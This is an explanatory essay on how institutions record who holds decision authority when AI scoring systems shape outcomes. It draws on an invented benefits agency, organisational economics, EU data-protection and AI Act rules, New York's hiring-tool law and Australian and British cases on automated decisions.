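# Recording who holds decision authority when institutions use AI

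## What decision authority is and why institutions record it

Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a matter on an institution's behalf, so that the outcome counts as the institution's own. If a caseworker with that power refuses a benefit claim, the agency has refused it, but the claim has not been refused if someone without the power writes "refused" on the form. Agencies, employers and insurers now use AI systems to score claims, rank applicants and flag cases, and outsiders often struggle to tell who exercised the power and when. Two kinds of document help to show this. An authority record is a standing document setting out who holds each power over a system, from when and within what limits. A decision record covers a single case and states what the system produced, who acted, what they did and why.

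Decision authority is different from influence over a decision and from accountability for its result. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, treats authority as permission to commit an organisation, and accountability as an obligation to give an account to someone who can question it. Hill notes that a person may have authority but little information, contribute expertise without any authority, or have to answer for a process whose design they cannot change. A law, delegation or job description may therefore give formal authority to one person or office while another has the actual influence over outcomes. Formal authority is easy to write down, but finding out who has the actual influence takes investigation.

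### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and runs them through a model it bought from a vendor. The model scores each claim from 0 to 100, and a score of 80 or more puts the claim on hold, which happens to 5,000 claims a year. Reviewers at the agency may release held claims, and they release 250 of them (5%). The other 4,750 stay on hold.

The reviewers share the decision with whoever set the cutoff and whoever trained the model. The cutoff of 80 put 5,000 claims on hold, and the model's training largely determined which 5,000. The reviewers, who look at individual claims, change the outcome for 250 a year by releasing them. The agency's organisation chart may not show who set the cutoff or who trained the model.

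### The powers inside a decision

Decision authority is a bundle of at least five powers, and an institution can hand each to a different person.

| Power | What its holder may do | In the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules and thresholds | Fix the criteria and cut-offs for all cases | Choosing 80 as the score for a hold |
| Deciding a case | Settle one person's matter in the institution's name | Granting or refusing a claim |
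| Overriding an output | Set aside the system's output in one case, before the decision or in making it | Releasing a held claim |
| Reversing a decision | Undo a decision that the institution has already made | Granting, on appeal, a claim that the agency refused |
| Stopping the system | Suspend or withdraw the system as a whole | Switching off the scoring for every claim |

Contesting a refusal means challenging it before someone who can reverse it. A claimant who does this holds none of these powers and depends on someone else having the fourth.

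*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides the decision process into initiation (proposing), ratification (choosing among proposals), implementation and monitoring. Fama and Jensen argue that large organisations keep ratification and monitoring away from the people who initiate and implement, because those people do not bear most of the financial effects of their decisions and would otherwise drift from the interests of those who do. But in a small organisation, where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, they thought it efficient for the same people to do all four. Their analysis covers private organisations, so it applies to a benefits agency only by analogy. It also has no separate step for reversing or stopping decisions, and these powers matter much more when a machine repeats the same judgement thousands of times.

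A simple written description can separate the power to decide cases and override the AI from the power to set the rules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a worked example from hiring. A hiring manager uses a suitability score to choose whom to interview and may ignore the score, while a human resources group defines the hiring process.

The wording of such a description matters because different kinds of authority leave different records. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes systems whose outputs people can override from systems that cannot act until a person has approved. A required approval produces an entry every time, whereas a power to override may produce one only when somebody uses it. At the invented agency, the 250 holds that reviewers released might each leave a note on file, while the other 4,750 might leave nothing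 to show whether a reviewer opened the claim.

### How institutions recorded authority before AI

Officials were losing track of who decided what long before AI, and they used legal instruments and records to prevent it. A statute creates an office and gives it powers. A delegation instrument passes some of those powers to another office or post, usually with limits. A signature ties a person to an act, and committee minutes record who attended and what the members resolved. In a parliamentary democracy, the delegations form a chain. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens that has informed much work on algorithmic accountability, traces this chain from voters to their representatives, then to ministers, and then to civil servants or separate agencies. Those given authority account for its use to those who delegated it.

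A recent EU law shows how much detail a delegation of authority can specify. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, lets the European Commission adopt certain secondary rules, known as delegated acts. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, the European Parliament and the Council gave the Commission further powers of this kind for five years from 27 July 2026. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the term ends, and the term renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects in time. Either can block a delegated act within three months. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain in force. The regulation also records its place and date, Strasbourg, 8 July 2026, and its signatories, R. Metsola for the Parliament and T. Byrne for the Council.

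An outsider can tell from that text who holds the power, for how long, who can veto its use and who can take it away. Few people would think to record the same details about a score of 80 in a fraud model, although that score may affect more people in a year than many delegated acts do.

Signatures and minutes can fail to show who was responsible for a decision, because decisions pass through many people, committee members leave before the results of the committee's ideas are known, and outsiders cannot establish who contributed what. Bovens called this the problem of many hands, and described organisational conduct as the interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for companies that develop the most advanced AI, would put a name on every major decision so that responsibility is not lost in committees. It expressly rejects using the name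 to blame one person for a whole institution's failure.

Institutions also record decision authority because staff leave. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* adopts the view of the political scientists March and Olsen that an organisation's legitimacy depends on being able to explain how it reached a decision, under what authority and on what basis. That explanation has to remain available after the people involved have gone.

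### What a scoring system and its vendor change

Rules that sort thousands of cases, such as an income limit in a benefits statute, are older than computers. Anyone can read an income limit and check a claim against it, but a cut-off score of 80 has no meaning without the model that produces the scores. If the vendor retrains that model, the same cut-off can select different people even though nobody at the agency has changed a rule.

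Automation can also change when someone exercises authority. Hill observes that for automated operational decisions, an executive may have exercised it earlier by approving objectives, thresholds and delegated permissions, so that oversight covers the policy and its exceptions rather than every transaction. This isn't wrong in itself, but the case files may contain no record of anyone exercising authority, because the only act that mattered was a manager's approval of the threshold of 80, perhaps two years before.

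Vendors also have influence, though no statute or delegation gave it to them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Asked who had designed those systems, 65% named in-house staff, 41% contractors or consultants, 32% organisations hired to build a custom system and 30% commercial multi-purpose products (respondents could give several answers). 39% said other businesses helped operate them. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are rough. Still, a record that covers only the institution's own staff would miss many of the people who shape these systems.

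Information can also lose its qualifications before it reaches the person with authority. Hill gives the example of an analysis that favours one option, with moderate confidence, if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summary it becomes "analysis identifies Option A as optimal", though each person may have summarised reasonably. Hill calls this process qualification attrition and offers it as a theory that still needs testing. At the invented agency, the vendor's engineers might warn that the scores are unreliable for self-employed claimants, but the sales summary might mention "strong overall accuracy", and the manager might approve 80 without hearing of the warning. The approval record would have the right name and date but no sign of the problem.

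Adding a reviewer does not fix this by itself. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, points out that a reviewer can satisfy a formal requirement for human involvement while lacking the information, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

### Accountability needs a forum

Bovens thought "accountability" had come to mean anything good about government, and proposed a narrow definition that people could check against the facts. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI system, the actor might be the institution or an accountable official, the named person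 or office that must answer for the system's use.

Scholars disagreed about whether accountability requires the last element, the possibility of sanctions. Some held that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who require possible sanctions, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The relationship can count as accountability even if nobody imposes a sanction. Bovens preferred the broader word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often effective in securing redress.

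A record supports one part of this definition, answerability, by giving the actor a basis for explaining and the forum something to ask about. Without a record, answerability often fails at the first step because the forum does not know whom to summon. Bovens noted that when many people contributed to a decision, forums tend to fall back on holding the whole organisation or its most senior official to account. He argued that judging each official by their actual contribution is fairer, but that it requires knowing what each one contributed.

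A record cannot create the forum, though, or the obligation to appear before it, or the consequences. Suppose the invented agency publishes a flawless authority record that names the manager who chose 80, and a claimant whose money has been on hold for three months reads it. If no tribunal, minister or auditor will take up the matter, knowing whom to blame does not help her. Bovens made the same point about transparency in general, which may give forums information but does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. Even real forums may be unable to impose consequences themselves. Many audit offices can expose mismanagement and recommend changes but cannot enforce them, and rely on parliament to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

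One can object that this understates the effect of publicity. Bovens counted having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence, and he thought many officials adjust their policies in advance because they expect a bad verdict. Both effects are real, but they depend on somebody paying attention.

### What different readers need from the record

Forums do not all want the same information. Bovens listed political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, each with its own criteria, and called this the problem of many eyes. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records about a system, such as accounts of how an institution commissioned, tested and deployed it, and records from a system, such as logs of what it did.

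To test whether the invented agency followed its own rules, an auditor needs dated records of who could change the cut-off, to compare with the settings and individual decision records for the same day. The auditor also needs some way to detect altered records. One respondent told Chappidi and colleagues that people had made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Of the 100 respondents, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

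An agency buying a system needs to know, before it signs, whether the vendor can change the model without asking, who can move the threshold, who can switch the system off, and whether the agency will have access to the logs. If it finds out only after a failure, it has probably lost its best chance to negotiate these terms.

An affected person needs much less information, but it has to be about her own case. She needs to know that a system scored her claim, which office made the decision and on what grounds, and who can reverse it. Technical documentation of the model will not help her much. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that AI developers give the supervisor a full record and publish a summary of who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object without being punished for it. The same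 arrangement would suit a benefits agency, except that a claimant could not learn from a public summary why her own payment stopped.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for a system mainly between a provider and a deployer. According to the definition reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the invented example, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An institution that commissions a model and runs it under its own name is harder to classify, because *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds it unclear how much control over outsourced development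 makes the customer a provider. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces these duties but contains no template for recording that authority, and the Article lets deployers organise their own resources for oversight.

None of these high-risk duties binds deployers yet. The National Law Review notes that they were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties will now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the postponement to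 delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment.

The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented agency were in the EU, had started using a high-risk model in 2026 and had not changed the model's design, it would have until that day to assign oversight to people with the necessary authority.

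## Who decides when a system's output shapes the outcome

A person can have the authority to make a decision and still have almost no influence on it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this happens by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper focuses mostly on companies, where shareholders have formal authority over a board that top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions send them.

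### Why an uninformed superior accepts a proposal

Their explanation rests on information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate suggested. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because some of the projects are bad and she might pick one of those if she chose blind. Her expected payoff is

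E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α (above 0 and at most 1) is the fraction of B that she can expect when the subordinate gets his favourite instead. The subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. If the superior's investigations succeed 20% of the time and the subordinate's 90%, he controls 72% of the choices without having the right to make any of them.

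In this model, accepting a proposal she can't assess is the superior's best choice, so urging her to be more critical would achieve little unless she also had a way to find out more. She investigates harder when more is at stake for her, and less when she expects the subordinate's interests to match her own. She is more likely to rubber-stamp proposals when she has many subordinates, because she has less attention for each, and when she must decide quickly, because she has less time to investigate.

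At the invented benefits agency, the reviewers are in the superior's position and the score takes the place of the subordinate's proposal. The analogy is imperfect because a scoring model has no motivation to lose, whereas Aghion and Tirole's subordinate puts in less effort if his boss keeps overruling him, which is one of their main arguments for leaving him alone. The model also has no interests of its own, though the vendor that trained it does. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies the distinction to workplaces that use AI, where the system may have better information while the worker has a better grasp of context. But only 14 of the 120 papers in its systematic review bore directly on how firms allocate decision authority, so there is little evidence yet on how well the theory fits.

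### What a count of overrulings can show

Aghion and Tirole suggested several ways to measure real authority. Researchers could use questionnaires, check who benefits from the decisions, or find out whose favour people in the organisation seek. At the agency, they could look at whose favour the vendor's sales staff seek. They could also count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. At the agency, that count is 250 releases out of 5,000 holds.

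Two different offices could produce that figure. Suppose reviewers in the first study all 5,000 files and disagree with 5% of the holds. Reviewers in the second have time for only 500 files, disagree with half of those holds and leave the other 4,500 claims on hold. Both offices release 250 claims, so nobody could tell from the release rate alone whether reviewers had judged every case or only a tenth of them.

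Aghion and Tirole cautioned that a count of overrulings can understate a superior's control, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never propose the project he wants. Similarly, if the manager chose a threshold of 80 because reviewers had kept releasing claims that scored lower, a low release rate would partly reflect the reviewers' influence.

### Outcomes that precede the reading of the file

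The model assumes that the superior at least receives a proposal about each choice. Many systems act earlier, by determining which cases a person sees, in what order, and what happens to the rest. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the right to give final approval. Their paper covers research teams and offers a framework rather than measurements, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the field.

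Ranking is the simplest case. A recruiter might receive 400 applications sorted by score, read from the top, and run out of time after 25. The employer then rejects the other 375 applicants because of the ranking and her lack of time. She has formed no view on any of them, yet she is the only person named in the file.

Triage sorts cases into queues by score. A claimant in the slow queue may eventually get a careful decision from an official who ignores her score. But if that decision takes three months and her rent is due in one month, the sorting has already affected her in a way the decision can't undo.

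A default is what happens when nobody acts, and it can matter more than the quality of the model. At the agency, a claim above the cut-off stays on hold until a reviewer releases it. In the office whose reviewers study only 500 files, this leaves 4,750 claims on hold. If the agency instead paid every flagged claim after two weeks unless a reviewer confirmed the hold, the same reviewers, studying the same files and reaching the same views, would leave only 250 on hold. The difference is 4,500 claimants, and whoever chose the default had more effect on them than the reviewers did.

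### Who decided the 1,900 holds?

Thresholds work in the same way, and their results can be hard to attribute. Suppose the invented agency's vendor issues an update that lowers the threshold from 80 to 75, and a manager at the agency accepts it. Over a year, 2,000 more claims go on hold, which brings the total to 7,000. Reviewers release 5% of the additional claims, the same share as before, so 100 claimants get their money and 1,900 stay on hold.

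The case file would name the reviewer as the decision-maker, since she had the power to release each of the 1,900 claims and didn't use it. But none of these claims would have reached her under the old threshold, and each was already on hold when it did. The unchanged 5% release rate is also suspicious. The additional claims scored between 75 and 79, lower than any the model had flagged before. If the scores carry any information, careful reviewers should find more of these claims to be sound and release a larger share. A flat rate suggests that something other than the merits limits releases, probably working hours. If reviewers used to spend 30 minutes on each of 5,000 files, the same 2,500 hours would allow about 21 minutes for each of 7,000. The change that sent them more claims also left them less able to judge each one, an effect Aghion and Tirole call overload.

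The manager had formal authority over the threshold and, unlike the reviewers, could have kept it at 80 for everyone. How much he decided in practice depends on what he knew. If the vendor's release note promised "improved sensitivity" and he clicked to accept, he was the uninformed superior, approving a proposal he couldn't assess. But this excuse is weaker for him than for the reviewers, because he could have asked someone to count how many of last year's claims had scored between 75 and 79. The count might have taken an afternoon, and he would have learned that the change involved about 2,000 people.

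The vendor chose the number 75, and without its update nothing would have changed. Its interests may also differ from the agency's. A vendor that advertises how much fraud its product catches gains from additional holds and bears little of the harm when they are mistaken. But the vendor has no power to commit the agency, and a claimant can't appeal to it.

The manager is the best answer to who decided the 1,900 holds as a group. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the vendor initiated the change and the manager ratified it, and only he could have stopped it for everyone at once. The reviewers are responsible for the 100 releases and for the holds they studied and chose to leave in place. This assumes that the manager could refuse the change. If the contract lets the vendor change thresholds on its own, the agency has given away its power to set the rule, even if its organisation chart still shows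 the manager holding it.

The change from 80 to 75 would not appear in any of the 1,900 decision records. To show who decided on it, the agency needs a separate entry that records who proposed the change, who accepted it and when, and how many additional holds they expected.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

A vendor in this position would probably reply that it only supplies scores and that its customer decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued much the same in a dispute that reached the EU's highest court.

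*OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023, case C-634/21) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it had on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual contractual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score already counted as an automated decision.

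The answer mattered because Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court identified three conditions that must all hold for the provision to apply.

1. There must be a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word. The Court read it broadly, because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and because an explanatory passage in the GDPR says that a decision "may include a measure". On this reading, the word can cover a calculated probability that someone will repay.
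2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described the scoring as automated.
3. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. For the Court of Justice, this was enough.

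The Court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a third party "draws strongly" on to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation responsible for the data, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

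The Court of Justice of the European Union left open whether SCHUFA came under one of these exceptions. According to its press release, the national court settles the dispute. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law could authorise the scoring, and it had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

### Does this stretch the word too far?

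One can object that a score is only preparation for a decision, since SCHUFA didn't refuse OQ a loan and had no power to. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, it is less clear that a score is a decision than that SCHUFA produces it automatically, and the Court relied on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same calculation is therefore a decision if the bank nearly always follows it but may not be one if the bank treats it as a minor factor, and the credit agency may not know which is happening. If the score is the decision, a loan officer who considers the application afterwards can't make that decision any less automated.

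The Court replied that the narrower reading would leave a gap. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ couldn't demand that information from SCHUFA. She could perhaps demand it from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't have it. The requirements for lawful automated decisions also wouldn't apply to the scoring, although the scoring largely determined the result. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that, in practice, the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency and not just the lender.

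The reply is convincing where one company produces the score and another acts on it. It is less helpful for deciding when a score plays a "determining role", because the Court used that phrase without giving a percentage. A bank that departs from the score in 5% of cases probably gives it a determining role, but it's unclear whether a bank that departs from it in 40% does. How often people depart from a score therefore has legal consequences, and an institution that doesn't record this will struggle to show which rules apply.

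At the invented agency, 95% of held claims stay on hold, which looks a lot like "almost all cases". But the agency runs the model itself, so the gap that worried the Court would exist only if the vendor wouldn't tell the agency how the model works. A court would also have to find that a hold affects a claimant as significantly as a refused loan, which shouldn't be difficult when she waits three months for her income.

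### A definition that lets employers exclude themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 also makes legal duties depend on how much an output influences a decision, but the employer is the first to assess that influence. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* explains that the law covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers who use such a tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

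The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), in effect since 5 July 2023. Under that rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other factors. When the rule was still a proposal, Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the definition of the tools was too narrow, given that the Council wanted to cover every tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement.

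Under the second test, the law covers a hiring tool if an employer gives its suitability score 34% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and references, because the score outweighs each of the others. Unless one of the other two tests applies, a competitor that gives the score 33% and the interview 34% owes no audit, public summary or notice, even if both companies would hire the same people. The test can also miss the score's actual influence, which it is supposed to measure, because it relies on the weights employers have written down, and a recruiter at the second company may follow the score almost every time despite its official weight.

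An employer that has posted no audit may have no scoring tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which from its website. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined what 391 employers had disclosed under the law. The term "null compliance" comes from employers' discretion over whether they are in scope. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the law has had limited effect because employers use this discretion.

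Even a published audit may not show whose choices produced the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* criticises official guidance that lets a vendor supply several employers' data for one audit, apparently merged into a single calculation. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If one employer selects 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, and another does the reverse, each has a ratio of 0.5. In the merged data, 30 of 200 people of each sex are selected, so the ratio is 1.0. Each employer may have chosen its own cut-off, and the merged ratio hides the effect of both choices.

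### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed staff at DCWP and two other city agencies, read policies and complaint data, and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. The auditors also rechecked DCWP's own review of 32 companies.

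According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the low number it received is weak evidence of how many employers complied.

DCWP found one instance of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances in the same set, involving matters such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and the public posting of results. Nobody has confirmed these as violations. DCWP didn't use its formal workbook for these assessments or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. All 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union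 that identified employers with published audits. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DCWP reviewed those audits poorly, but it can't show how many employers wrongly decided that the law didn't cover them, because every company in the sample had already accepted that it did.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and tool demonstrations more often, which could show how much weight recruiters give to a score in practice. But it declined to research why complaints were so few or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so it is still unlikely to contact an employer that has decided on its own that its tool is out of scope.

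DLA Piper advises employers to list all their hiring software and analyse how they weigh and use each tool's output. That would create a record of the judgement that everything else in the law depends on, but none of the three duties requires employers to make that record.

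## When the system makes the decision itself

A fully automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. For example, the model at the invented benefits agency might refuse a claim and send the letter before anyone opens the file. This raises a legal problem that doesn't arise when a reviewer sees the model's score and makes the decision. The law gives decision authority to people, offices and organisations, and a computer program is none of these. It can't hold a post, defend itself before a tribunal or pay compensation. Unless the law attributes the program's output to someone who can, a court may find that nobody made a decision.

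### Statutes that supply a decision-maker

Britain has allowed computers to decide benefit claims since the late 1990s. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* covers decisions that fall to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, under listed laws on matters such as jobseekers' benefits, pensions and child support. An officer acting under the minister's authority may make these decisions, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Where a contractor may make the decision, a computer that the contractor is responsible for operating may also make it.

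The section requires someone to be responsible for the machine, but not for each decision. If a computer refuses 300 claims overnight, the officer responsible for it could be unaware of a single claimant's name. It is also unclear what "operation" includes. At the invented agency, one manager might keep the servers running while another chose the cut-off of 80, and each could plausibly say that the other was responsible for a refusal. To prevent this, the agency's authority record would have to name the officer and list their responsibilities.

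In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the federal government's bills. According to its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system that itself makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and the legislation must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Bills typically do this by deeming the system's decision to be the nominee's own. The nominee is usually the minister or a senior official such as the head of the department. OPC also lists bodies with their own legal personality among the usual nominees, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person. Someone challenging such a body's decision would know which body to bring the challenge against, but not which person is responsible for the system.

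Deeming is a legal fiction, but it helps the claimant by giving her a decision she can challenge and an official who must defend it, even though that official never saw her claim. It doesn't identify who chose the rules. If the vendor's update lowers the threshold from 80 to 75, a deeming clause attributes every resulting refusal to the agency's chief executive, even if the chief executive has never heard of the threshold.

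Deeming is also harder to justify when the law calls for judgement. An income limit is an objective test, but whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work, or is a fit and proper person to hold a licence, depends on an evaluation of that person's circumstances. OPC warns that Senate committees will check whether a system would apply fixed criteria to decisions that an official should make on the merits of each case. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. In Britain, the barristers' magazine Counsel warns that automated welfare decisions without enough human oversight may amount to unlawful fettering or unlawful delegation of authority.

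### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

If no statute attributes a system's output to anyone, a court may have to determine whether anyone made a decision at all. The leading Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), which involved a template letter rather than an AI system.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office roughly A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A Mr Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to both men and then entered some details into a "template bulk issue letter". A computer system generated the letter, with the Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom, and sent it from another location without Celantano having read it.

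The letter offered to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described that figure as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the office cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office no longer had the power to do this because it had already used that power in the letter. The court therefore had to decide whether the letter was a decision about the interest.

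Celantano had the formal authority to decide the request, because the Commissioner had delegated the power to the Deputy Commissioner and Celantano could act in the Deputy Commissioner's name. But Celantano wrongly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than A$75,000, and he testified that he had made no decision on the request. His file note supported his testimony. It recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charged".

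All three judges thought that the letter, read naturally, meant what Pintarich had taken it to mean. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him. They held that making a decision generally involves both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano had reached one only about the payment date, so that was the only decision the letter expressed. They accepted that this result might seem unfair and that people might no longer be able to rely on official letters, but said that the facts were unusual and that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter.

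Kerr, the third judge, disagreed. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was handling this request and was doing his ordinary job, so the letter met that test. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not. If such a letter did not count as a decision, Kerr argued, an official could renounce a decision by pointing to a difference between what he had thought and what he had sent. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare. Departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only on review, and he wrote that the usual description of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

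The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the majority's ruling stands.

### What each answer does for a claimant

The majority said that its two elements might not apply to every issue, so a later court could treat a fully automated refusal differently. If a court did apply them, the result would be strange when an agency's model refused or granted claims, no person considered the files, and no statute attributed the results to an official. A refused claimant might have no decision to appeal against, and a successful one might have none to rely on if the agency later demanded its money back.

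Kerr's test would protect both claimants, because both letters look like decisions of the agency. But it can bind an agency to its mistakes. If a faulty update sent out 2,000 approvals overnight, the agency would have made 2,000 decisions that nobody there wanted. Kerr pointed out, however, that correcting a decision is different from denying that it exists, and courts correct slips in their orders without claiming that they never made the orders. Kerr's approach is better for institutions that choose to send decisions automatically, because the agency can test its templates, while the recipient of a letter can't find out what an official was thinking. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article that uses the case to examine automated decisions, also argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

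Where Parliament has passed a deeming statute, it avoids most of this dispute because it specifies who made the decision, so nobody has to look for a mental process. Pintarich's case also shows how much can depend on a decision record. The file note helped prove that Celantano was still considering the interest, but there was no evidence of which templates he had chosen or what they contained.

### Australia's planned framework

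Australia has authorised automated decisions one statute at a time. For example, Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* notes that section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The case for a general law comes from Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering alleged welfare debts. A Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful and, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*, asked the government to consider a consistent legislative framework for automation in government services.

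That framework is still a plan. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and received 20 survey responses and more than 40 submissions, according to its August 2025 summary. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that she describes as a single standard for the whole of government, with mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and a right to review. OPAX's page on the bill (2026) listed it as before parliament that day. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported when the bill was introduced that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards.

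Ministers have proposed automating decisions that call for judgement. As introduced, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would have let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion. iTnews reports that Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the proposal would make automated decisions harder to review. Parliament had passed new NDIS laws by late August.

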